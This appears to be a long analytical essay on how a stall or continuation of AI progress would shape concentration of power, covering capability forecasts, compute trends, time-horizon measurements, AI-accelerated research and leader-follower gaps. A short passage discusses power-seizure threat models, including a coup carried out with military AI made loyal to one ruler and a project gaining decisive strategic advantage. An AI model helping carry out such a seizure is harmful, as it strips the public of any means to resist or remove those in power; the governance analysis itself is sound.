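# If AI Progress Stalls or Continues: What Each Path Means for the Concentration of Power

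## What it means for AI progress to stall or continue, and for power to be concentrated

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can train the most capable systems. Nobody knows how long the improvement will last, and researchers who study AI governance disagree about who would gain power if it continued or stopped. By concentration of power they mean, roughly, that a few people, firms or states come to decide matters that affect many others, who lose the means to resist or remove them. There are decent arguments for the common view that power will spread out if AI stalls and gather in fewer hands if AI keeps improving, but the answer depends on what one means by "stall" and "power", because each word covers several things that can change separately.

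### Four trajectories to 2030

The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, released or not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a paper on where the frontier might stand in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possibilities into four classes.

| Class | What AI can do in 2030 | Longest software task | Assumption behind that figure |
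|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and needs detailed prompting and review | 4 hours | Task length levels off at double the 2025 figure |
| Progress slows | AI works as a useful computer-using assistant on well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer |
| Progress continues | AI carries out many month-long professional projects in digital settings, while people set the goals and bounds | 24 days | Doubling goes on at its recent rate |
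| Progress accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursues broad strategic goals on its own | Over a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster |

The third column gives the time a human expert would need for a software job that AI finishes by itself more than half the time. AI's abilities vary a lot between kinds of task, which one number per class doesn't show. In the stall scenario, for example, AI can answer science questions that would take an expert a day, but it can do only about three minutes' worth of ordinary computer use.

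Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Their evidence ends in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that a December 2025 test put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours on this kind of measure. Real systems therefore passed the stall scenario's 2030 level within about two months of the cut-off. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level, and the OECD paper allows for progress that continues to 2027 and then flattens.

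A stall is a period of years in which frontier capability hardly rises, whatever its level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several possible causes: diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing power ("compute") or other inputs, a sharp drop in investment, and a lack of new algorithmic ideas. A technical ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, whereas an investment crash may put weaker firms out of business first. The OECD's stall category also includes halts caused by policy. A deliberate slowdown deserves separate treatment because whoever chooses it also has a say in whom it restricts.

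### Capability, cost and adoption

Someone who says that AI has stalled could mean a stall in frontier capability, in the cost of a fixed capability, or in adoption. Frontier capability is what the best systems can do. The cost of a fixed capability is what it takes to get a given task done once some system can do it. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use AI, and how much they let it do unsupervised. Frontier capability can stall while costs keep falling and adoption keeps growing.

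*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates three yearly growth factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third. Together these multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If investors stop raising their spending, the other two factors still multiply to 4.5, so the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

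The algorithmic factor is the weak point in the estimate of a millionfold fall in costs. Hobbs and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute, in which case an investment crash would slow it too. Hardware gains alone would cut costs by a factor of about 58 over ten years, which is large but far short of a millionfold. Genewein and colleagues note that lower costs matter less in adversarial uses such as cyber-defence, where last year's model at a thousandth of the price may be of little help against an opponent who has this year's.

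The pace of AI adoption doesn't depend only on the pace of AI progress. In the OECD's stall scenario, companies keep building applications and people keep adopting them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes two futures with the same slowed progress, one with limited adoption and one with enough to displace many workers. AI researchers also seem to distinguish progress from adoption. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Different framings of the same definition shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so the wording of the questions probably explains some of that 69-year gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

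### Three arenas of power

Power today is unequal but fairly dispersed globally. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as one percent. Power could become concentrated in a market, within a state, or between states, and the concentration would look different in each.

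Power in a market is concentrated when a few firms come to control something that others need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of cloud computing, where a few providers own the infrastructure that AI development requires. Such firms can raise prices or turn customers away, but they cannot tax or arrest anyone.

Within a state, power becomes concentrated when a ruler or faction escapes the checks that others place on it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an automated military coup. Coups have always needed soldiers who obey or at least stand aside. If a government trains its military AI to be loyal to the head of state rather than to the law, whoever holds that office can stage a coup without the soldiers' consent.

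Power is concentrated between states when one country becomes so much richer or better armed than the rest that they can no longer refuse it anything important. 80,000 Hours describes a country that keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and outgrows the rest of the world. How plausible this is depends heavily on the growth rates. If a country with a quarter of world output grows at 3% a year while everyone else grows at 2%, it needs almost six centuries to reach a 99% share. If it grows at 20% while everyone else grows at 3%, it needs about 37 years. These rates are only illustrative, and rivals would have every reason to interfere, but the difference in timing shows why people worry about this when progress is rapid and hardly ever when a country has an ordinary economic lead.

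Power in one area can bring power in another, as when wealth buys political influence. Measures to prevent concentration can also conflict. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours points out that it may make it easier for a government official to do so.

Unequal wealth is related to concentrated power but distinct from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, treats centralised power and unfairly shared benefits as a single risk. One of the experts cited the ten biggest firms' share of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as evidence that centralisation has already happened. That share reflects what investors expect those firms to earn, and is at best indirect evidence about whether anyone can overrule them. Power could also be concentrated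 without most people being poor, since in a very rich automated economy they might live comfortably and still have no say in anything.

The distinction between who develops AI and who controls its use also matters in all three arenas. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and almost none of them had any say over the bomb. Control can be dispersed even when development is concentrated, because one company may sell its system to thousands of organisations that use it for their own, conflicting purposes. The reverse is also possible. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined the three largest AI corporations selling their data to a government that uses it to watch everyone. The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to who controls AI's use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated access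 nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can hold the users to account and contest their decisions.

### How the question arose

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. His answer depended on the length of "takeoff", the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, leading projects in the historical cases Bostrom considered were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff is shorter than that lag, the leader finishes before any other project begins. It may then hold what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. If takeoff lasts decades, several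 projects are likely to go through it at the same time.

In August 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared a fast takeoff, lasting days, weeks or months, with a slow one, lasting years or decades. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many powerful actors, since a commercial developer would license its system widely and competitors would have time to catch up. In the short term, that would preserve something closer to the existing balance of power. They added that it isn't clear whether an outcome with many powerful actors is good overall.

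Others doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a dissent printed with Grace's summary, observed that new technologies normally spread, and that their owners usually sell or lease them because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

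That number is out of date because the budgets have grown. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest-spending US companies would put $736 billion into capital investment over 2025 and 2026, or about $74 billion per company per year. By Christiano's arithmetic, a firm with that budget needs a multiple of about 140. The true figure is higher, because not all of the money goes to AI and the world economy has also grown, but it is still far below 10,000. This does not affect Christiano's point about selling and leasing.

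The word "slow" is also ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a gradual takeoff because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any system before anybody builds the system itself. But he thought the slightly worse version would already transform the economy and confer enormous military strength. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one actor could still gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, though he presented this as at best one argument among many.

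More recent writers have dropped the idea of a single winner. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their work, describes a group of accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues (both 2025), in which people gradually lose influence as AI spreads through society. This can happen without any project leaping ahead. But according to the critique, these accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI keeps improving without interruption.

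### The common hypothesis, and the level at which progress stops

The common hypothesis is that stalled progress spreads power and continued progress concentrates it. If progress stalls, the leader can't advance any further, so followers catch up and many parties end up with the same tools. While progress continues, the leader keeps advancing, and followers may become unable to catch up if the leader's AI speeds up its own research. 80,000 Hours, which regards extreme concentration as a pressing danger, accepts the first half of this hypothesis under certain conditions. It expects that no developer could gain and keep a big lead if important capabilities have a low ceiling or if automated AI research feeds back on itself only weakly.

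The takeoff debate did not establish this, because it compared faster progress with slower progress, and even a slow takeoff ends in machines far beyond human ability, while a stall may not. Stalled progress has had less attention. Sarma and colleagues say that sustained stagnation would substantially alter the strategic landscape, but they don't develop the scenario. There are also plausible exceptions on both sides. Continued progress under strong commercial competition could give everyone access to ever better models. Even if progress stalls, a government that wants to watch its citizens more closely may need only cheaper copies of existing technology.

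The level at which progress stops matters as much as whether it stops. If AI had levelled off where the OECD's stall scenario puts it, people would still have to prompt it, supply the context and check the results, so employers, armies and tax offices would still need staff who can object or quit. If progress instead stopped at the "accelerates" level, AI could do almost all professional work in digital settings, and its cost would keep falling. Rival firms and states might well catch up, which would spread power among them. But governments look after their citizens partly because citizens work and pay taxes, and that reason would weaken even if AI never improved again. A stall at this level could therefore disperse power in the market while concentrating it within the state.

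A stall that began in late 2026 would fall between these two. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have already proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also expect that many cognitive tasks may still require people. If AI progress stopped today, the concentration of power would depend largely on which tasks those are, and on whether the people who do them could use the need for their work to bargain.

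## What drives AI progress and whether it is slowing in 2026

The likelihood of a stall depends on what has driven AI progress so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with algorithms multiplying it by 3, investment by 2.5 and hardware by 1.5. Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of this growth, investment 38% and hardware 17%.

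The hardware figure is the best supported, since compute per dollar has risen at about that rate for six decades. The investment figure is based on the last ten years. For algorithms, Genewein and colleagues cite measurements showing that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year. They also cite a 2025 estimate of sixfold yearly gains for modern models, which would double the total from 11.25 to 22.5.

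Effective compute doesn't increase ability at a fixed rate. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, ability also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results, have predicted quite well how performance improves with compute, but only over a limited range, and the curves eventually flatten. Frontier capability could therefore stall while all three inputs keep growing.

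### What could stop each input

Chips and electricity limit the hardware side, because a company that wants ten times the compute needs chip factories, data centre sites and power. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Chip sales reflect both better hardware and higher spending, so the 2.5 replaces the combined hardware and investment factor of 3.75. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and a tenfold increase takes about 14 months instead of 11. This slowdown is far from a stall, and it is smaller than the uncertainty about the algorithmic factor.

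Investor confidence could fail much faster than chip supply. The unsigned article *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a "key part of the investment thesis". If investors are paying for that, they might withdraw when it disappoints, even while ordinary AI products sell well. If spending only stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still raise effective compute tenfold every 18 months, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

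Data is a different sort of limit. Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly written by people ("pretraining"). Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and experiments in which models got worse after repeated training on their own unfiltered output. To get more data, developers can let a model use extra compute to improve its answers and then train the next model on the best ones, or they can generate experience in simulated environments. Both methods use compute to produce data, so a shortage of text increases demand for chips. Both also need some way to tell good output from bad, which is easy when the output is a computer program but hard when it is a business strategy.

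The algorithmic factor could shrink because research gets harder. Once researchers have used up the easy ideas, the same effort yields less, and they may need larger experiments to find new ones. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from 3-fold to 1.5-fold and chip capacity grew at Epoch's rate, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year, about a third of the original estimate.

More money or chips might not help at all if current methods have a limit, and no one can predict when a new method will be invented. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's methods won't reach human-level general intelligence without additions, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They also suggest that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They leave open whether any of these obstacles would stop progress for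 years or only slow it.

### The pace in late 2026

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives an AI system the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needed. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

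METR (2026) calculated that the frontier's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's estimate after adding much longer tasks and found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

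In the OECD's stall scenario, the length of tasks AI can complete levels off at about four hours, a tenth of a forty-hour working week, so the scenario's description of what AI can do after a stall is out of date.

The trend in these numbers appears more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend would also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

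Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The problem mostly inflates estimates of earlier progress, because the best models have been past the half-hour mark since early 2025. If anything, it makes the recent doublings more impressive compared with the earlier ones.

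The more serious doubt concerns work that no program can score. In one test in METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

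Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he finds that the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real-world task length grew as fast as the benchmark's, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI can replace employees, but it isn't evidence of a stall, since the internal figures are also rising.

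Mathematics shows how far AI has come where answers can be checked. Besides the result on fluid flow, Genewein and colleagues point to AI-generated candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can verify. If progress at the frontier had stalled in 2025, AI would not have produced these results. They are weaker evidence of the yearly rate of progress,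 because nobody has a scale for comparing famous problems, and they come from a field where reinforcement learning works unusually well.

Much of the recent gain seems to come from better methods rather than bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

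If Kaplan is right, slower growth in chip capacity matters less than the Epoch figure suggests. But Kaplan also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. A severe chip shortage could therefore slow progress in algorithms too, after some delay.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

If AI does a growing part of AI research, algorithms could improve without more people or money, and under certain conditions each improvement could speed up the next. The leading companies give differing accounts of how far this has gone, and one company's own statements seem to conflict.

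Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. In October, the news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

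Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays on its old trend, because the research has become harder or because people spend the hours saved waiting for experiments to finish. The two statements also had different audiences. A finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a safety report, while Sekhon says investors are betting on self-improvement. The October report deserves more weight because it addresses the overall pace, which would have to change for a company to pull away from its rivals, but it covers only one company.

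Staff from METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

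Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help and at twice its old pace with it.

One reason for caution is that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Another reason is that few people can check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to withhold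 information that could help other developers go faster.

In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the same report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just under twofold and an acknowledgment that the true figure might be higher. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR is therefore small compared with the uncertainty both admit.

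Studies of individual researchers give similar results but measure something narrower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this means a researcher's total output more than doubled, if each line of code is worth as much as before. For example, in a standard economic model where coding counts for half of a researcher's output, merging eight times as much code with nothing else changed multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and his argument depends mostly on the assumption about quality. AI makes code easy to produce, so people may merge code they would once not have bothered to write.

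METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also describes an experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this cleaner evidence than counts of merged code. But it was a pilot on one task with an obvious numerical target, and deciding what to aim for is often the harder part of research.

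### How forecasts of a slowdown have fared

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people who followed METR's chart found the model underwhelming. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong that its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. One commenter took the result as strong evidence against forecasts of ever-faster growth and couldn't see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

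They were right about 2025. The time horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, nearly five hours, was only about double GPT-5's. But GPT-5 was not the start of a plateau. Fifteen months after its release, a horizon of forty hours was more than 17 times as long as GPT-5's, or about four doublings. The task suite changed in between, which makes that ratio inexact, but the error is hardly large enough to hide a stall.

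In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. The reasoning is sound, because developers can multiply a small budget quickly, but once it makes up most of the total it can only grow as fast as the total. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute, so the forecast's condition has been met. But METR's November figure is still tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. The forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true.

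Pretraining loss could have misled people even earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, had about the same loss of 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. Someone who tracked only loss that year would have seen a plateau just as reinforcement learning was becoming another way to improve models.

Forecasts about single companies have done no better. In the summer of 2026, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, was less absolute but also expected a long wait for the next Gemini. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, five months before the earliest date in FutureSearch's 80% range. The release doesn't prove SemiAnalysis wrong about the lead, which FutureSearch expected Google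 to regain around mid-2027, but it shows how easily experts mistake a gap between one developer's models for the end of its progress.

Growth could still plateau, and the fact that earlier predictions that it would stop were wrong is little help in predicting when it will. METR has seen no sign of slowing in its data but points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so we can't work out where it is from the current trend.

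### How to tell a stall from a pause

A gap of a few months between models is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially if it occurs at only one company. At the present rate, a full year without improvement would leave time horizons about ten times shorter than the trend predicts, a shortfall much larger than the uncertainty in METR's method. If this happened at several leading developers at once, the likely explanation would be a limit they share.

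Tests of whether AI progress is slowing would have to leave room for improvement. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but only to 90.2% by 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. The plateau shows that the test can no longer measure much improvement. Open-ended work and work with checkable answers need separate tests, because progress could stop in one and continue in the other.

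A burst of progress can also make the following months look like a stall. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a sudden jump by Anthropic, including an unusually large increase in training compute. A jump caused by extra compute brings forward later gains, and the company can't keep repeating it, so slower progress afterwards would only return it to the old trend.

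Trends in compute, research effort and spending can also help explain a stall. If compute and research effort keep growing for a year or more but AI abilities don't, the cause is probably diminishing returns or a missing method. If spending falls first, the cause is financial, and progress could resume when funding recovers. Falling prices for existing abilities aren't evidence for or against a stall, since they can continue through one.

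AI companies keep much of this information private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measurements would help, but outsiders would also need test results for unreleased models. Without them, outsiders would struggle to tell a company that was keeping its best model to itself from one that had run out of ideas.

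## How the pace of progress sets the gap between leaders and followers

An AI developer that is six months behind another needs six months to reach a capability the leader already has. Power depends less on this lag than on the capability gap, which is the difference between what the two developers' systems can do at a given time. A six-month lag can mean a small gap or a large one, depending on how fast the leader is improving.

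### From months to multiples

If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower repeats every step L years later, the leader always has g^L times the follower's effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a six-month lag gives the leader 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much. If growth rose to 100-fold a year, the same lag would mean a tenfold gap. If investors stopped raising their spending and growth fell to 4.5-fold a year, the gap would be 2.1-fold.

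If the leader stops improving, the follower keeps advancing along the same path. Three months into the stall, the gap has shrunk from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold, and after six months it is gone. Any stall that lasts longer than the lag closes the gap, unless whatever stopped the leader also stops the follower at a lower level.

Growth could also speed up, for example because AI takes over more of AI research. In the simplest version, the leader's level at time t is 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. A follower that lags by L years is at 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t). If the lag stays at half a year, that factor is 1.25 when T is two years away, 2 when T is half a year away, and 6 when T is about five weeks away.

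In this example, there is little warning, because the gap doesn't exceed the 3.2 produced by steady tenfold growth until about twelve weeks before T. The gap also can't keep widening, because no real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before that point. Once the curve has been flat for longer than the lag, the follower has caught up. With a fixed lag, a large gap therefore lasts only a few months longer than the fast growth. It would matter in the long run if the leader used that time to do something its followers couldn't undo.

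These ratios compare effective compute, not ability or power. If each step in ability takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, a 3.2-fold gap is half a step. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, also grows about tenfold a year, so when the leader's system can manage forty-hour tasks, a follower six months behind would have one that manages tasks of about thirteen hours. A customer whose tasks take five hours might not notice the difference, but a much smaller one could decide a contest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the examples of share trading, where a slight speed advantage is enough to profit from tiny inefficiencies, and lawsuits, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument.

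Power also depends on how many copies of a system its owner can run. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. If a stall closed the gap between the two countries' models, the United States could still run about five times as many copies.

### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leader's advantage

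People who expect followers to catch up usually point to falling costs. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, any improvement in chips or algorithms has two effects, which they adapted from an earlier paper about data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spender can reach levels nobody has reached before.

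Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first afford to train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the investor has a much more capable model. Capabilities can therefore spread to everyone while the leader stays ahead, so a fall in the price of last year's capabilities is weak evidence about who has the newest ones.

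A ceiling on performance changes this, because it stops the performance effect while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest developer can't do noticeably better than a student. This is the mechanism behind the hypothesis that a stall spreads power.

How long a follower takes to catch up depends on why progress stalled. A follower that copies nothing and has a tenth of the leader's compute budget reaches the leader's ceiling once efficiency has improved tenfold. If hardware and algorithms together keep improving 4.5-fold a year, that takes about a year and a half. If algorithms stop improving and hardware alone improves 1.5-fold a year, it takes nearly six years. If neither improves, the follower stays where it is unless it finds more money or copies the leader. A stall caused by the end of efficiency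 gains could therefore preserve the gap rather than close it.

### What determines the lag

By the same arithmetic, at tenfold yearly growth, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be roughly a year behind if nothing else helped it. Many followers today have about that disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most measured lags are shorter than a year, so these followers are probably benefiting from the leaders in some way.

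Published research used to be the easiest thing for followers to get. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues note that it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers can still learn a good deal just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also built their own "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep working during that time.

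Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers. These moves shorten followers' lag behind leaders only if followers gain more from them than leaders do, and the richest companies are well placed to hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at China's DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, favours followers much more clearly. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy and the savings vary enormously between benchmarks. If the true saving were threefold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 3.3-fold, which is a lag of about six months at tenfold yearly growth. That is close to the measured lag, but other savings could explain the measurement just as well.

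Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation goes on. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, while one successful distillation of a DeepSeek model took only about 4 billion. But the newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation can have contributed only a little to Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments instead. Followers can also distill only the models that leaders let others use, and leaders may withhold their best ones.

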